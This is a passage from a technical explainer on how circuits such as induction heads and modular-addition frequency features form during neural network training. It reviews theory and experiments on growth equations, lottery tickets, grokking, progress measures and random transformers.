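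$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} \approx -p\left(4\beta + \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

(The main text of the paper has a minus sign inside the last bracket. The derivation in its appendix gives the plus.)

These equations describe the three-part race. The quantity $\alpha^2 - 2\beta^2$ stays constant, so as the magnitudes grow, $\alpha$ approaches $\sqrt{2}\,\beta$. Once the phases are aligned, $\beta$ therefore grows at a rate of about $2p\beta^2$, which is the growth law for $k=3$ with the remaining error close to its maximum. The three factors are the input wave, counted twice because of the square, and the output wave. A frequency misaligned by less than a quarter turn grows slowly until it has rotated into alignment, and one misaligned by more than that shrinks first.

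*Which frequency wins*

He and colleagues prove that if all of a neuron's frequencies start with the same small magnitude and random phases, the one with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate. They first show that a frequency that starts better aligned than another is larger at every later time. They then show that the ratio between the top two grows without limit. This could take very long if the two started almost equally aligned, so the result holds with high probability rather than always. With 11 random misalignments between 0 and 180 degrees, the smallest averages 15 degrees and the next 30.

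According to the paper's introduction, the winning frequency also has the largest starting magnitude, but the proof assumes that all starting magnitudes are equal. The evidence for magnitude comes from an experiment that varied starting magnitude and misalignment, then measured how large the frequency had become after 10,000 steps. A larger starting magnitude and a smaller misalignment each made the frequency grow larger.

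The equations let us compare the advantages of better alignment and larger starting magnitude. When the starting magnitudes are equal in both layers, a perfectly aligned frequency takes 0.62 units of time to run away, and one that starts a quarter turn out takes 0.75. The time is inversely proportional to the starting magnitude, so a 21% larger starting magnitude makes up for a quarter turn of misalignment. In ordinary random weights, the magnitudes of different frequencies typically vary by about half their average. The proof therefore leaves out a factor that probably decides many of the races between frequencies in a real network.

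Michaud's circle left open what advantage the winning frequency had over the others at the start. Here the advantage is that the output weights already happen to fit the input weights. An experimenter could compute this fit before training and use it to predict which frequency will win in each neuron.

This lottery happens separately inside each neuron, though. If 512 neurons settle independently on one of 11 frequencies each, every frequency gets about 47 neurons and the chance that any is left out is negligible. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues examined used only 5 of its 56 frequencies, so something must make its neurons settle on the same few. One candidate is the shared input layer, since every neuron in the transformer receives the same vectors for the numbers, whereas every neuron in this network has its own input weights. The equations don't cover a shared input layer.

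*Grokking in the same network*

To produce grokking, He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay. They divide the run into three stages:

1. The network memorizes the training pairs. All frequencies grow, at different speeds, as in the lottery, and by the end one frequency stands out in each neuron among a lot of residue. Test accuracy reaches about 70%, but only because the network treats $x+y$ and $y+x$ alike. It fails on every test pair whose mirror image was not in the training set.
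2. The loss still pushes the weights up while weight decay prunes the weaker frequencies. The test loss falls sharply.
3. From about step 10,000 the training loss is nearly zero, and weight decay slowly removes what remains of the other frequencies.

The network memorized some training pairs before others. After about 1,000 steps, it had mastered the pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, but its accuracy on the other training pairs, which it learned later, had fallen to zero.

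The winning frequencies emerge during memorization, so the competition within each neuron is largely over by the time test accuracy on new pairs improves. Measuring the influence of chance near that improvement would therefore be too late.

*How far the equations reach*

The lottery equations describe neurons with a square activation while their weights are small. He et al. report that this activation often makes training unstable, because a few neurons with favourable phases grow so fast that the rest never catch up. With ReLU, the single-frequency pattern is only approximate. Small amounts leak into multiples of the main frequency, and the leakage to the $r$-th multiple falls as $1/r^2$.

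In the two-circuit model, an early lead grows more when the starting weights are small. Suppose a three-part circuit has a 5% lead. If the circuits start at 0.02 and 0.019, the leader ends with 98% of the output. If they start at 0.2 and 0.19, it ends with only 65%, because the lead has less time to grow. A theory that assumes very small starting weights will therefore predict that the leading circuit takes a larger share of the output than it will in a network with ordinary starting weights.

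### Plateaus, drops and the order of learning

In the races so far, the competing circuits were equally useful. When some are more useful than others, the data can determine which is learned first. Theorists call the typical pattern of learning saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction, such as the point where all circuits have strength zero. The loss stays nearly flat while training is near one saddle, then drops as training moves on to the next, where it flattens again.

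*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a simplified transformer learns in stages if its weights start at a small scale $\varepsilon$. Only the diagonal of each attention matrix can change in this transformer, so the network depends on its attention weights only through products of two numbers, $u_i v_i$. In each stage, the loss stays flat for a time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and then at most one product grows from almost nothing to full size. The product with the strongest gradient at the start of training grows first.

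The starting weights hardly matter to this order. Products of two grow exponentially, and as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, differences in gradient overwhelm differences in starting size. But this is special to products of two. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, give a formula for the general case. A neuron (or a simple attention head) with small weights of overall size $r$ grows as

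$$\frac{dr}{dt} = k\,r^{\,k-1}\,U$$

where $U$, the utility, measures how well the neuron's output matches the error that the rest of the network leaves. This is again the growth law of the two-circuit model, with usefulness added. If $U$ stays constant, a neuron that starts at size $r_0$ becomes active after a time

$$\tau = \frac{\ln(1/r_0)}{2U}\ \text{ for } k=2, \qquad \tau = \frac{1/r_0 - 1}{3U}\ \text{ for } k=3$$

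Suppose one neuron is 10% less useful than its competitor. With $k=2$, it needs to start twice as large to keep up with a competitor that starts at 0.001, and four times as large if the competitor starts at a millionth. This ratio keeps rising as the starting weights get smaller. With $k=3$, it needs to start only 11% larger, whatever the scale. In circuits with three or more interacting parts, such as the induction head, the starting weights therefore still affect which neuron wins, however small they are. Theories built on products of two factors will tend to underestimate this effect.

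*Order and competition in one theory*

Kunin and colleagues describe training as two alternating phases. In the first, dormant neurons, whose weights are near zero, race to become active. They rotate quickly towards useful directions but grow slowly, and the loss barely changes. In the second, the first neuron to reach full size joins the active neurons, which together reduce the loss as far as they can. This changes the remaining error, and therefore the utility of every neuron that is still dormant. The next race starts from the directions and sizes those neurons have already reached.

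They apply the theory to modular addition with inputs that contain different amounts of each frequency. One experiment used modulus 20, 18 neurons and three waves with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the three waves in that order, and the theory closely matched the training curve. Utility is proportional to the cube of the coefficient, so a wave with half the coefficient takes eight times as long to learn from the same starting point.

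In the experiments of He and colleagues, by contrast, each number is a separate symbol, and such an input contains all frequencies in equal amounts. The data then don't favour any frequency, so the random starting weights determine which are learned first. The two theories fit together, because the data determine the order if they rank the features, and the lottery determines it otherwise.

Kunin and colleagues also analyse a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. Each head is a product of three factors (its value, key and query), and dormant heads compete to learn the strongest pattern in the data that no active head has learned yet. The data determine which pattern comes next, and the starting weights influence which head learns it. So this theory contains both ordered steps and competition between dormant heads.

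The theory may not contain stepwise formation in Nanda and colleagues' sense. In the addition example, the second wave was useful from the start and came later only because it was slower than the first. The waves occur in sequence, but none depends on an earlier one, unlike a lens, which is useless without a light-detecting membrane behind it.

However, this theory also allows a stronger kind of dependence, in which learning one part makes another useful. Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let the target be $y = x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$. The covariance of $x_2$ with the target is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so at first the network gains nothing by using $x_2$. Once it has fitted $x_1$ as well as it can, with a coefficient of 0.75, the remaining error is $0.25\,x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$, and its covariance with $x_2$ is −0.375. The network in this example is a diagonal linear network,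 and Kunin and colleagues prove that their description of such networks becomes exact as the starting weights shrink to zero.

Even here, the second part responds only to the error that the first leaves. It doesn't take the first part's output as input, whereas an induction head uses what the previous-token head writes. Their theory covers networks with two layers of weights, in which neurons affect each other only through the error. They name this as its main limitation, and it is a serious one for explaining the induction head.

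*Attention heads that compete and then divide the work*

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, observed order and competition in a one-layer transformer with real softmax attention. The next token in their data depended on the previous 12, in three groups of four, and the most recent group mattered most. With three heads, training went as follows:

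- At the start, every head spread its attention evenly.
- By step 60, all three heads were attending mainly to the most important group.
- By step 300, one had moved to the second group.
- By step 1,000, each head had a group of its own.

This differs from the two-circuit model, in which the losing circuit stays near zero. Here all the heads first learn the same thing, and then one stops contributing to it while the others compensate.

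When Yüksel and colleagues made all three groups equally important, random differences determined which pattern the network learned first, and it then learned the other two together. When they gave the heads identical attention weights at the start, the network learned the first pattern and then got stuck, because identical heads receive identical gradients and can never specialize. The first step therefore needed no fragment in the starting weights, but the later steps needed the heads to differ. This is close to what Nanda and colleagues suspected, with the data setting the order and small random differences determining each head's role. But the three patterns add up instead of depending on each other, so the task doesn't include the hard part of forming an induction head.

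### From a proof to a trained transformer

The equations show that, in a simplified model, gradient descent can build a circuit whose parts are useless alone, provided that every part is present to some small degree. It needs neither noise nor a useful first step. A particular transformer may still have learned its induction head differently, since an early use for copying would also have been sufficient.

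The proofs also exclude random search by assumption, because they all use gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no random batches. The absence of random search from these theories is therefore not evidence against it. Theorists study random batches in other settings, such as sparse parity, where the answer depends on a small, hidden subset of the input bits.

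Changing the training method can change the order of learning. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) analyses sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks weights whose loss stays low when they are slightly disturbed. It finds that the method amplifies minor features first and shifts to major ones later, which does not happen under ordinary gradient descent. Most transformers are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. In the two-circuit model without noise, strong and weak circuits would then grow at nearly the same speed, so starting values of 0.02 and 0.01 would end in a nearly even split. Real networks needn't behave like that, since He and colleagues used a version of Adam and still found one frequency per neuron. Still, the model's winner-take-all result depends on the optimizer as well as on the circuit.

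Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested their result without the simplifications of the proof by training image transformers and the language model GPT-2 with Adam. They measured the rank of the change in the attention matrices, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the weights have moved. The rank rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the starting weights. In the image transformers, this pattern was clearer when the starting weights were smaller. These results match the theory's predictions, but a matrix can gain directions one after another without each of them being a recognizable part of a circuit. The proof also doesn't cover the cross-entropy loss used to train language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the link between saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the specialization of attention heads is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

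The equations are most useful for predicting the effects of interventions, such as halving all the relevant starting weights and leaving everything else unchanged. If the circuit grows from three-part fragments, this should roughly double the wait before the loss drops. If the circuit has only two parts, the wait should lengthen by a fixed amount. If one part has an early use of its own, as copying does, and the starting weights were already small, the wait should hardly change. Adam and the normalization layers in standard transformers would blur these differences, so the test would be cleanest with plain gradient descent on a small attention-only network.

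## Measurements taken during training

In the equations for a growing circuit, most of the growth happens while the loss is still flat. To check this in a real network, researchers need to compute a progress measure, a number that tracks the circuit itself, at many points during training. However, they usually decide what counts as progress after they have worked out what the finished network does.

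### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures for addition modulo 113. For each candidate answer, the network's logits for all pairs of inputs form a 113 by 113 grid. A Fourier transform splits this grid into waves without losing information. The addition algorithm needs only the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting every frequency except the key frequencies and a constant. It measures how well the network would do with the addition algorithm alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorized answers should be spread over all frequencies, so deleting a few should hardly affect them. A high excluded loss therefore means the network relies on the addition algorithm even for pairs it once memorized.

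An invented example shows how the two measures behave. Suppose that on a training pair, memorization adds $m$ to the right answer's logit, the addition circuit adds $c$, and the logits of the 112 wrong answers stay at zero. On an unseen pair, the circuit still adds $c$ to the right answer's logit, but memorization adds $m$ to the logit of one wrong answer instead. The network gradually shifts from memorization to the circuit, so $m$ falls and $c$ rises while their sum stays at 12.

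| $m$ | $c$ | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on the unseen pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 4.73 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.0007 | 0.04 | 1.12 | 4.05 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.0007 | 1.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 12 | 0.0007 | 4.73 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

The circuit grows by the same amount from each row to the next, and the training loss stays constant. But the network gets the unseen pair wrong until $c$ exceeds $m$, so test accuracy jumps partway through this steady growth. By the second row, restricted loss has fallen by three quarters, but the network still gets the unseen pair wrong.

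Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide their main run into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. During memorization, excluded loss fell along with training loss, and restricted loss stayed high. During circuit formation, which began at epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although training and test loss were both flat. During cleanup, which began after epoch 9,400, excluded loss levelled off, restricted loss kept falling, and test loss suddenly dropped.

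The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly while the circuit formed and sharply during the final cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove both stages. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network without weight decay. It never generalized, and its excluded loss did not rise, so long training alone is not enough to raise excluded loss.

### What the smooth growth rules out

Excluded loss rose long before test accuracy changed, so the jump in accuracy can't be the moment when a random search found the algorithm. But smooth growth fits lottery-ticket selection and stepwise formation about equally well, because in both the gradient strengthens something useful from early on. Restricted and excluded loss can't distinguish these two explanations. Both losses are calculated from the logits, at the end of the computation, so they don't show whether the waves in the input layer formed before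 the parts that combine them.

Nanda and colleagues did track one property separately at the input and the output, the concentration of the weights on a few frequencies. At both ends, it increased slowly at first and then quickly during cleanup, and neither end clearly led. But the quick increase came when weight decay was removing the other frequencies, so it is better evidence about cleanup than about how the circuit started.

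A weak circuit also has very little effect on a loss-based measure. In the example above, a circuit that raises the right logit by 0.1 lowers restricted loss only from 4.73 to 4.63. A circuit could therefore already have been growing before epoch 1,400, while restricted loss was still high. In the smaller network that He and colleagues trained, the winning frequencies emerged during memorization. The size of each frequency in the weights would have been a more sensitive measure for this period.

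A more serious problem is that Nanda and colleagues chose which frequencies to measure in hindsight. They identified the five key frequencies in the finished network, then measured those five at earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. These measures do not track the other 51 frequencies.

Selecting the strongest frequencies after training can make random movement look like steady growth. Suppose that the strengths of all 56 frequencies start at zero and wander at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, and that their standard deviation at the end is 1. The five strongest will then average about 1.75. Halfway through, the same five will have averaged about 0.88, because a random walk that ends at a given height has on average covered half the distance in half the time. Their average strength therefore rises in a straight line.

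The main run had no gradient noise, which already counts against this kind of wandering. The problem remains for networks trained on random batches whenever the progress measure is defined in terms of the circuit the network ended up with.

Nanda and colleagues mention a version of excluded loss that doesn't require choosing the frequencies in advance from the finished network. It computes excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and takes the largest value. They report that the curves look broadly similar but don't include the plots. Taking the maximum again discards information about the frequencies the network didn't end up using. Keeping all 56 curves would show whether the frequencies it did end up using had the highest values from the beginning or passed others during training.

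The finished network's input layer represents six frequencies with noticeable strength, but its later layers make significant use of only five. The sixth may have competed with the others and lost late in training, or it may be a remnant that never mattered. Tracking it during training would help determine which.

### Counting tokens before counting pairs

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studied a task that does need an induction head. Each training sequence came from its own Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one. The chains mostly had two or three possible tokens. The transition probabilities differed between sequences, so the network had to estimate them from the text so far. The best method is to find all earlier copies of the current token and count what followed them.

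A simpler method is to count how often each token has occurred and ignore the order. How much this helps depends on the chain. In the uneven chain below, A follows A 90% of the time and follows B 50% of the time. In the balanced chain, each token follows itself 90% of the time. The losses are in nats and assume a context long enough for accurate counts.

| Method | Loss, uneven chain | Loss, balanced chain |
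|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Counting single tokens | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Counting pairs | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Two-layer transformers learned these methods in the order the table lists them. Their loss fell quickly to the level of single-token counting, stayed near it for a long time, and then dropped almost to the best possible value. Edelman and colleagues also compared the network's predictions with those of each method, and found them closest to single-token counting during the plateau and to pair counting after the second drop. A one-layer transformer's loss never dropped a second time. When the next token depended on the previous two, the network learned to count single tokens, then pairs, then triples.

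This looks like stepwise formation. The network first learned to count single tokens, which amounts to copying with evenly spread attention. Counting therefore gives the copying half of an induction head an early use, as random-token data also does.

Edelman and colleagues then trained a network on chains in which single-token counts carry no information, as in the balanced example. It learned much faster and without a long plateau, even when they tested it on the original mixture of chains. This suggests that the network did not need the counting stage, and they conclude that the simpler method may delay the better one.

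Some of the extra speed could also come from the greater benefit of pair counting in the new data. Pair counting improves on the best simpler method by 0.37 nats in the balanced chain, compared with 0.06 in the uneven chain. But the induction head formed without the early use for copying, so that early use was not necessary in this task.

A simplified model of the same circuit shows how single-token counting could interfere with pair counting. Its first layer is a list of weights $v$, one for each distance back in the sequence. Its second layer is a matrix $W$ that matches the current token with the tokens the first layer has recorded. Pair counting requires $v$ to be concentrated on one step back and $W$ to match each token with itself, whereas single-token counting requires $v$ to be concentrated on the current position and $W$ to be uniform.

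Edelman and colleagues start with all entries of $v$ equal and all entries of $W$ equal. They prove that after one step of gradient descent, $W$ already favours matching each token with itself, but $v$ favours the current position, which suits counting single tokens and is wrong for pairs. The entry of $v$ for the previous position becomes the largest only after the second step. So the matching half of the induction circuit forms first, and the previous-token half gets a useful gradient only because of it. The evidence for this order was less clear in their full transformers.

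The model begins with a first layer that spreads its attention evenly and a second layer that can learn to use it. This is close to the rough circuit in Nanda and colleagues' lottery-ticket explanation, but here the rough circuit doesn't depend on luck, because any network whose first layer starts with roughly even attention has one. The model also contains no rival circuits for training to select among. If the same holds in a larger transformer, random differences between the starting weights could affect which heads take on the two roles without being needed for the circuit to form.

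The proof also predicts that the first layer should develop a bias towards attending three or five tokens back as well as one, even though only one step back is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop in the loss. It is better evidence of directed growth than a smooth curve, because the prediction is specific and follows from the gradient, while random search gives no reason to expect it.

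### Progress during a plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, used a progress measure that doesn't depend on the finished network. Their transformer received 16 numbers and had to output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17, after first copying the opening number. The task itself determines which positions the network should attend to for each output. They could therefore measure the share of attention on the right positions without looking at what the network eventually learned:

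$$\text{attention progress} = \frac{\text{attention on the positions the task requires}}{\text{total attention}}$$

The experiment used attention without a softmax, so attention weights could be negative and both sums use absolute values. The measure rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over training. Between steps 50 and 150 it rose noticeably while the loss hardly changed. The network had only one attention head, so there were no losing heads to leave out, but the result also can't show competition between heads.

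The network copied the opening number correctly long before it could add. Copying was useful early, but it was a separate, easier task and not part of the addition circuit. Gopalani and Hu found similar partial solutions in other tasks. When adding two numbers of up to four digits, for example, their network first learned the leading digit of the answer, which is always 0 or 1. Nanda and colleagues had seen a separate drop in the loss for each digit of a five-digit addition. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a model to fill in missing entries of a matrix, and it copied its masked input until the loss suddenly dropped. Stages like these show that some outputs are easier to learn than others, but not that a circuit's later parts build on its earlier ones.

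Gopalani and Hu also found that the network became less varied before it improved. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were the same as the next output. The internal vectors at different output positions became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical direction). If the vectors have equal length and consist of a shared component plus unrelated differences, only about 5% of their squared length distinguishes one position from another. Neither effect was present at the start. Any useful fragment in the starting weights would have had to survive this period, which a comparison of only the first and last checkpoints would miss.

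The evidence here includes interventions as well as timing. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the right positions by 10 from the start of training, the plateau shortened. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. When they gave a new network the finished embeddings and attention pattern, it learned the rest with no significant plateau. Giving it the finished MLP layer instead made little difference. In the simple equations where the parts of a circuit multiply each other, supplying any part at full strength speeds up the others. In these experiments only attention had that effect, which suggests that one slow part determined the timing.

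### Addition first, variables later

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of a part that was useful before the whole circuit existed. Its two-layer transformer added numbers modulo 59, with variables standing in for some of the numbers. For example, a sequence might assign 17 to b and 42 to a, and the model then had to compute b + 19. In other sequences, it had to compute a plain sum such as 17 + 32.

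In the finished network, the first layer records each variable's name at the number assigned to it. The second layer uses these records to find the right numbers, much as an induction head does, and passes them to an MLP layer that adds them. Exoo and colleagues tracked the parts separately:

- During the first 5,000 steps, the network learned to add. By the end of this period it got all the plain sums right.
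- Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, the lookup of variables sharpened, and accuracy on sums with variables rose rapidly.
- Between steps 14,500 and 16,000, the network corrected a remaining weakness with the variable b in second place, a position in which it had never seen b during training.

The addition part was therefore useful by itself, and it stayed in use. The vectors that enter the MLP layer are nearly the same whether a sum contains variables or plain numbers. Given the two numbers directly, the second layer's output weights and the MLP layer add correctly for 99.94% of all pairs. The addition part resembles the light-detecting membrane in Nanda and colleagues' comparison with the eye, because a later part made each useful in more situations. Exoo and colleagues analysed the mechanism in one run, and the accuracy curves of a second run have similar jumps at different times.

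The order alone doesn't prove that the lookup depended on addition, because two parts that grow independently at different speeds will also finish one after the other. Plain sums may be easier to learn, and the network might have learned both parts together if it had never seen plain sums. Exoo and colleagues varied how often sums with two variables occurred, but plain sums were always at least as common as those. Establishing dependence requires keeping addition from forming, for instance by holding that part fixed during training, and checking whether the lookup still forms.

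They do offer a theoretical argument for dependence. In a simplified version of their network, once addition works, the gradient pushes the second layer to match each variable in the sum with the number assigned to it. This explains how the lookup could build on the addition circuit. But the argument assumes that the first layer already records the variable names, which a previous-token head does, so it doesn't explain how the two halves of the lookup came together, the original puzzle about the induction head.

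Towards the end of the first 5,000 steps, before the lookup worked properly, a simple classifier could already read the variable's name from the vector of its number about 80% of the time. So some record of the name existed before the second layer made full use of it. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether the first-layer head had already started to specialize or still spread its attention over many tokens, including the right one, as in the rough circuit that Nanda and colleagues describe.

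### Language models

Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form suddenly in language models with up to 13 billion parameters. But they saved too few checkpoints of the large models to establish the order in which the circuit's heads formed. The order would be especially interesting in models trained on ordinary text, where the previous-token head may be useful early in training.

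Edelman and colleagues cite parallel work by Hoogland and colleagues, who observed similar stages in transformers trained on language and on a synthetic regression task. Hoogland and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient during training. It describes the shape of the loss around the current weights, roughly how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. Researchers can compute it without knowing the final circuit, which removes the problem of hindsight. However, a change in the coefficient doesn't identify which head changed, or whether an earlier part made the change possible.

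More recently, Gopalani and Hu examined published training checkpoints of four Pythia language models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They gave each checkpoint 100 science questions, let it generate eight tokens per question, and measured the cosine similarity between the internal vectors behind those tokens. The average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 with the random starting weights. Within a few training steps it rose above 0.9, and many of the answers consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. The loss of variety seen in the small network therefore also occurs in real language models. But these measurements concern the output as a whole and don't show which circuits were forming.

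They found a similar pattern in OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, although its earliest published checkpoint is from step 150. The similarity was about 0.93 at that checkpoint and about 0.43 at the next, at step 600. Most of the recovery took place between two checkpoints. In the network of Exoo and colleagues, the variable lookup sharpened within 100 steps. Steps in models of such different sizes aren't directly comparable, but a change that fast could easily happen between checkpoints.

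The lack of checkpoints from the start of training makes it even harder to tell a lottery ticket from a lucky find in the first 200 steps, the case that Nanda considered hard. OLMo-2's first published checkpoint comes three quarters of the way through that period. Separating the two in a language model would require the random starting weights, closely spaced checkpoints from the first few hundred steps, and measurements of every candidate head, not only those that became induction heads.

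## Experiments on the starting weights

A record of one training run can't show what would have happened from a different start, so experimenters have to change the starting weights, or keep them and change something else. The lottery-ticket explanation takes its name from the best-known experiment of this kind, but that experiment tests a different claim from the one Nanda and colleagues make about circuits.

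### Subnetworks that train well

Engineers can often delete over 90% of a trained network's weights without making it less accurate, but a network that small usually learns badly from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that it can learn well if it starts from the right values. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose random starting weights, save a copy, and train the network.
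2. Delete the weights that ended up closest to zero. The list of surviving weights is the mask.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
4. Train again with only those weights.

Frankle and Carbin usually repeated this cycle. If each round deletes 20% of the remaining weights, seven rounds leave about 21% of the original weights. At that size, a network for recognizing handwritten digits reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples kept out of training) 38% sooner than the full network. They then kept the mask but gave the surviving weights new random values. Training took 2.51 times as long as with the original values, and the network was half a percentage point less accurate.

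The pattern of connections therefore can't explain the result by itself. It may contribute, though, since in two of the larger image networks, moderately pruned versions with new random values were as accurate as the full network or more accurate.

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large random network contains a much smaller subnetwork, the winning ticket, that when trained alone can match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. The hypothesis concerns how well the subnetwork learns and doesn't require it to compute anything useful before training. Nanda and colleagues, however, suppose that a rough circuit already lowers the loss slightly at that point.

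In the two-circuit model, for example, a three-part circuit that starts at 0.02 has almost no output, but it would be a good winning ticket if everything else were deleted.

Frankle and Carbin also suggested, as an "untested conjecture", that ordinary training finds and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights. This is closer to Nanda and colleagues' explanation. Retraining a winning ticket in isolation doesn't test the conjecture, because the competing subnetworks are gone. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that many studies support the original hypothesis, but that researchers still lack an agreed experimental setup.

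### What a mask can carry back from training

*Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* applies the pruning procedure to grokking. The main network was an MLP that learned addition modulo 67 from 40% of the examples. After it had generalized, the researchers deleted 60% of its weights, reset the rest to their starting values and retrained it. They measured the delay in generalization as the steps needed to reach 95% test accuracy divided by the steps needed to reach 95% training accuracy.

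In the retrained subnetworks, test accuracy rose at nearly the same time as training accuracy, so most of the delay between them disappeared. Deleting 70% of the weights made the delay shortest. Heavier pruning made the network slower to fit its training examples, so the subnetworks weren't simply learning everything faster. The delay also shrank in a one-layer transformer, and on polynomial regression, sparse parity and handwritten digits.

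The researchers considered two simpler explanations:

- **Smaller weights.** A pruned network has a smaller total weight, and grokking depends on weight size. They shrank all the weights of a full network until its total matched the subnetwork's, but it still generalized much later.
- **Fewer weights.** They deleted the same proportion of weights at random, or with three methods that choose what to delete before training. All of these networks did worse than the full network.

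These controls show that it matters which weights survive. But the mask comes from a trained network, so it can carry information about training back to the starting weights. Suppose that a thousand weights start evenly spread between −1 and 1, that training adds 0.5 to each, and that every weight that ends up closer to zero than 1 is then deleted. The survivors are those that started above 0.5, and their starting values average 0.75, although the average over all the weights was zero. The reset subnetwork therefore starts with a strong bias in the direction that training moved the weights. New random values remove this bias and make the subnetwork learn more slowly. Frankle and Carbin's control would give the same result if the original network had itself started with a useful bias.

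In the grokking experiments, the masks contained learned structure, visible as periodic patterns like those in the trained weights. Masks chosen before training had no such patterns. Subnetworks taken before epoch 25,000 never fully generalized. The early network may still have contained a useful fragment that pruning missed, since pruning by size keeps the largest weights, and early in training those may mostly serve memorization.

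Choosing which weights to delete can even replace ordinary learning. The researchers took a network that had memorized its training examples, froze its weights, and used a method called edge-popup to learn which ones to delete. After 2,000 epochs, average test accuracy was 92%. None of the remaining weights had changed, so the improvement came from the choice of which weights to delete.

To test the lottery-ticket explanation, experimenters need to define the useful fragment without looking at the trained network.

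### Circuits in random transformers

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested what a transformer's random layers can do without training. They froze the attention and MLP layers at their starting values and trained only the input embeddings (the vectors for tokens and positions) and the output layer. The transformers had two layers. The table gives median test accuracy over ten starts, and width is the number of entries in each vector.

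| Task | Frozen layers, width 1,024 | Frozen layers, width 16 | Full training, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value that followed a marker | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding two 10-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The marker task resembles the one that induction heads solve. Given the sequence a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b, the network must answer 2. In a wide network with frozen layers, a first-layer head attended from each value to the marker before it, and a second-layer head attended from the final b to the 2. So two random heads worked as a previous-token head and an induction head, with no change to their own weights.

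This is possible because the embeddings determine what a head responds to. Ignoring the tokens themselves, a first-layer head with a fixed matrix $W$ scores position $j$ from position $i$ by

$$\text{score}_{ij} = p_i^{\top} W p_j$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the trainable position vectors. Training can therefore choose vectors for which the score is highest at the previous position. A sequence with 30 pairs and a final marker has 61 positions and 1,891 such scores. At width 1,024 the position vectors contain 62,464 adjustable numbers, but at width 16 only 976. This count isn't a proof, because the network doesn't need an exact value for every score, but it suggests why width matters so much.

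Zhong and Andreas provide evidence that the answers are not stored in the trained embeddings. On a task of memorizing random associations, a transformer with frozen layers got only 4.5% right, compared with 80.5% after full training. The modular addition results also come from pairs the network had not seen in training.

The untrained network contains the circuit only in a limited sense. When Zhong and Andreas trained the output layer alone, accuracy was 17.7% on the marker task and 0.4% on unseen additions, roughly what guessing would give. So with random embeddings, the output layer could not read out the answers. The random layers can carry out the computation once the input is suitably encoded, but gradient descent has to find that encoding.

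*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a fully random transformer reproduce a standard statistical estimator, which predicts a weighted average of known examples. The prompt serves the same purpose as the trained embeddings in Zhong and Andreas's experiments.

Frozen networks of width 1,024 reliably solved all four tasks from different random starts, which also makes the results weaker evidence for a lottery. If nearly every wide network contains usable material for an induction head, the circuit doesn't depend on a lucky start. Edelman and colleagues' simplified model also suggests that it doesn't.

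Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training develops these same mechanisms or entirely different ones. To test this, an experimenter could train only the embeddings of an untrained network and rank its heads by how well they perform the roles of previous-token head and induction head. The experimenter could then train the whole network from the same starting weights and check whether the highest-ranked heads take on those roles.

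### Predicting the winning frequency

In modular addition, researchers can define the competing fragments in advance because the random embeddings already contain every possible frequency. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) used this in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* to test whether the starting weights predict which frequencies survive. They trained an MLP, which typically kept three to five frequencies after training.

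Researchers trained 50 networks from the same starting embeddings, varying the random weights in the other layers and the choice of training examples. They did this for each of ten sets of embeddings. The correlation between a frequency's starting strength and the share of runs in which it survived was 0.85.

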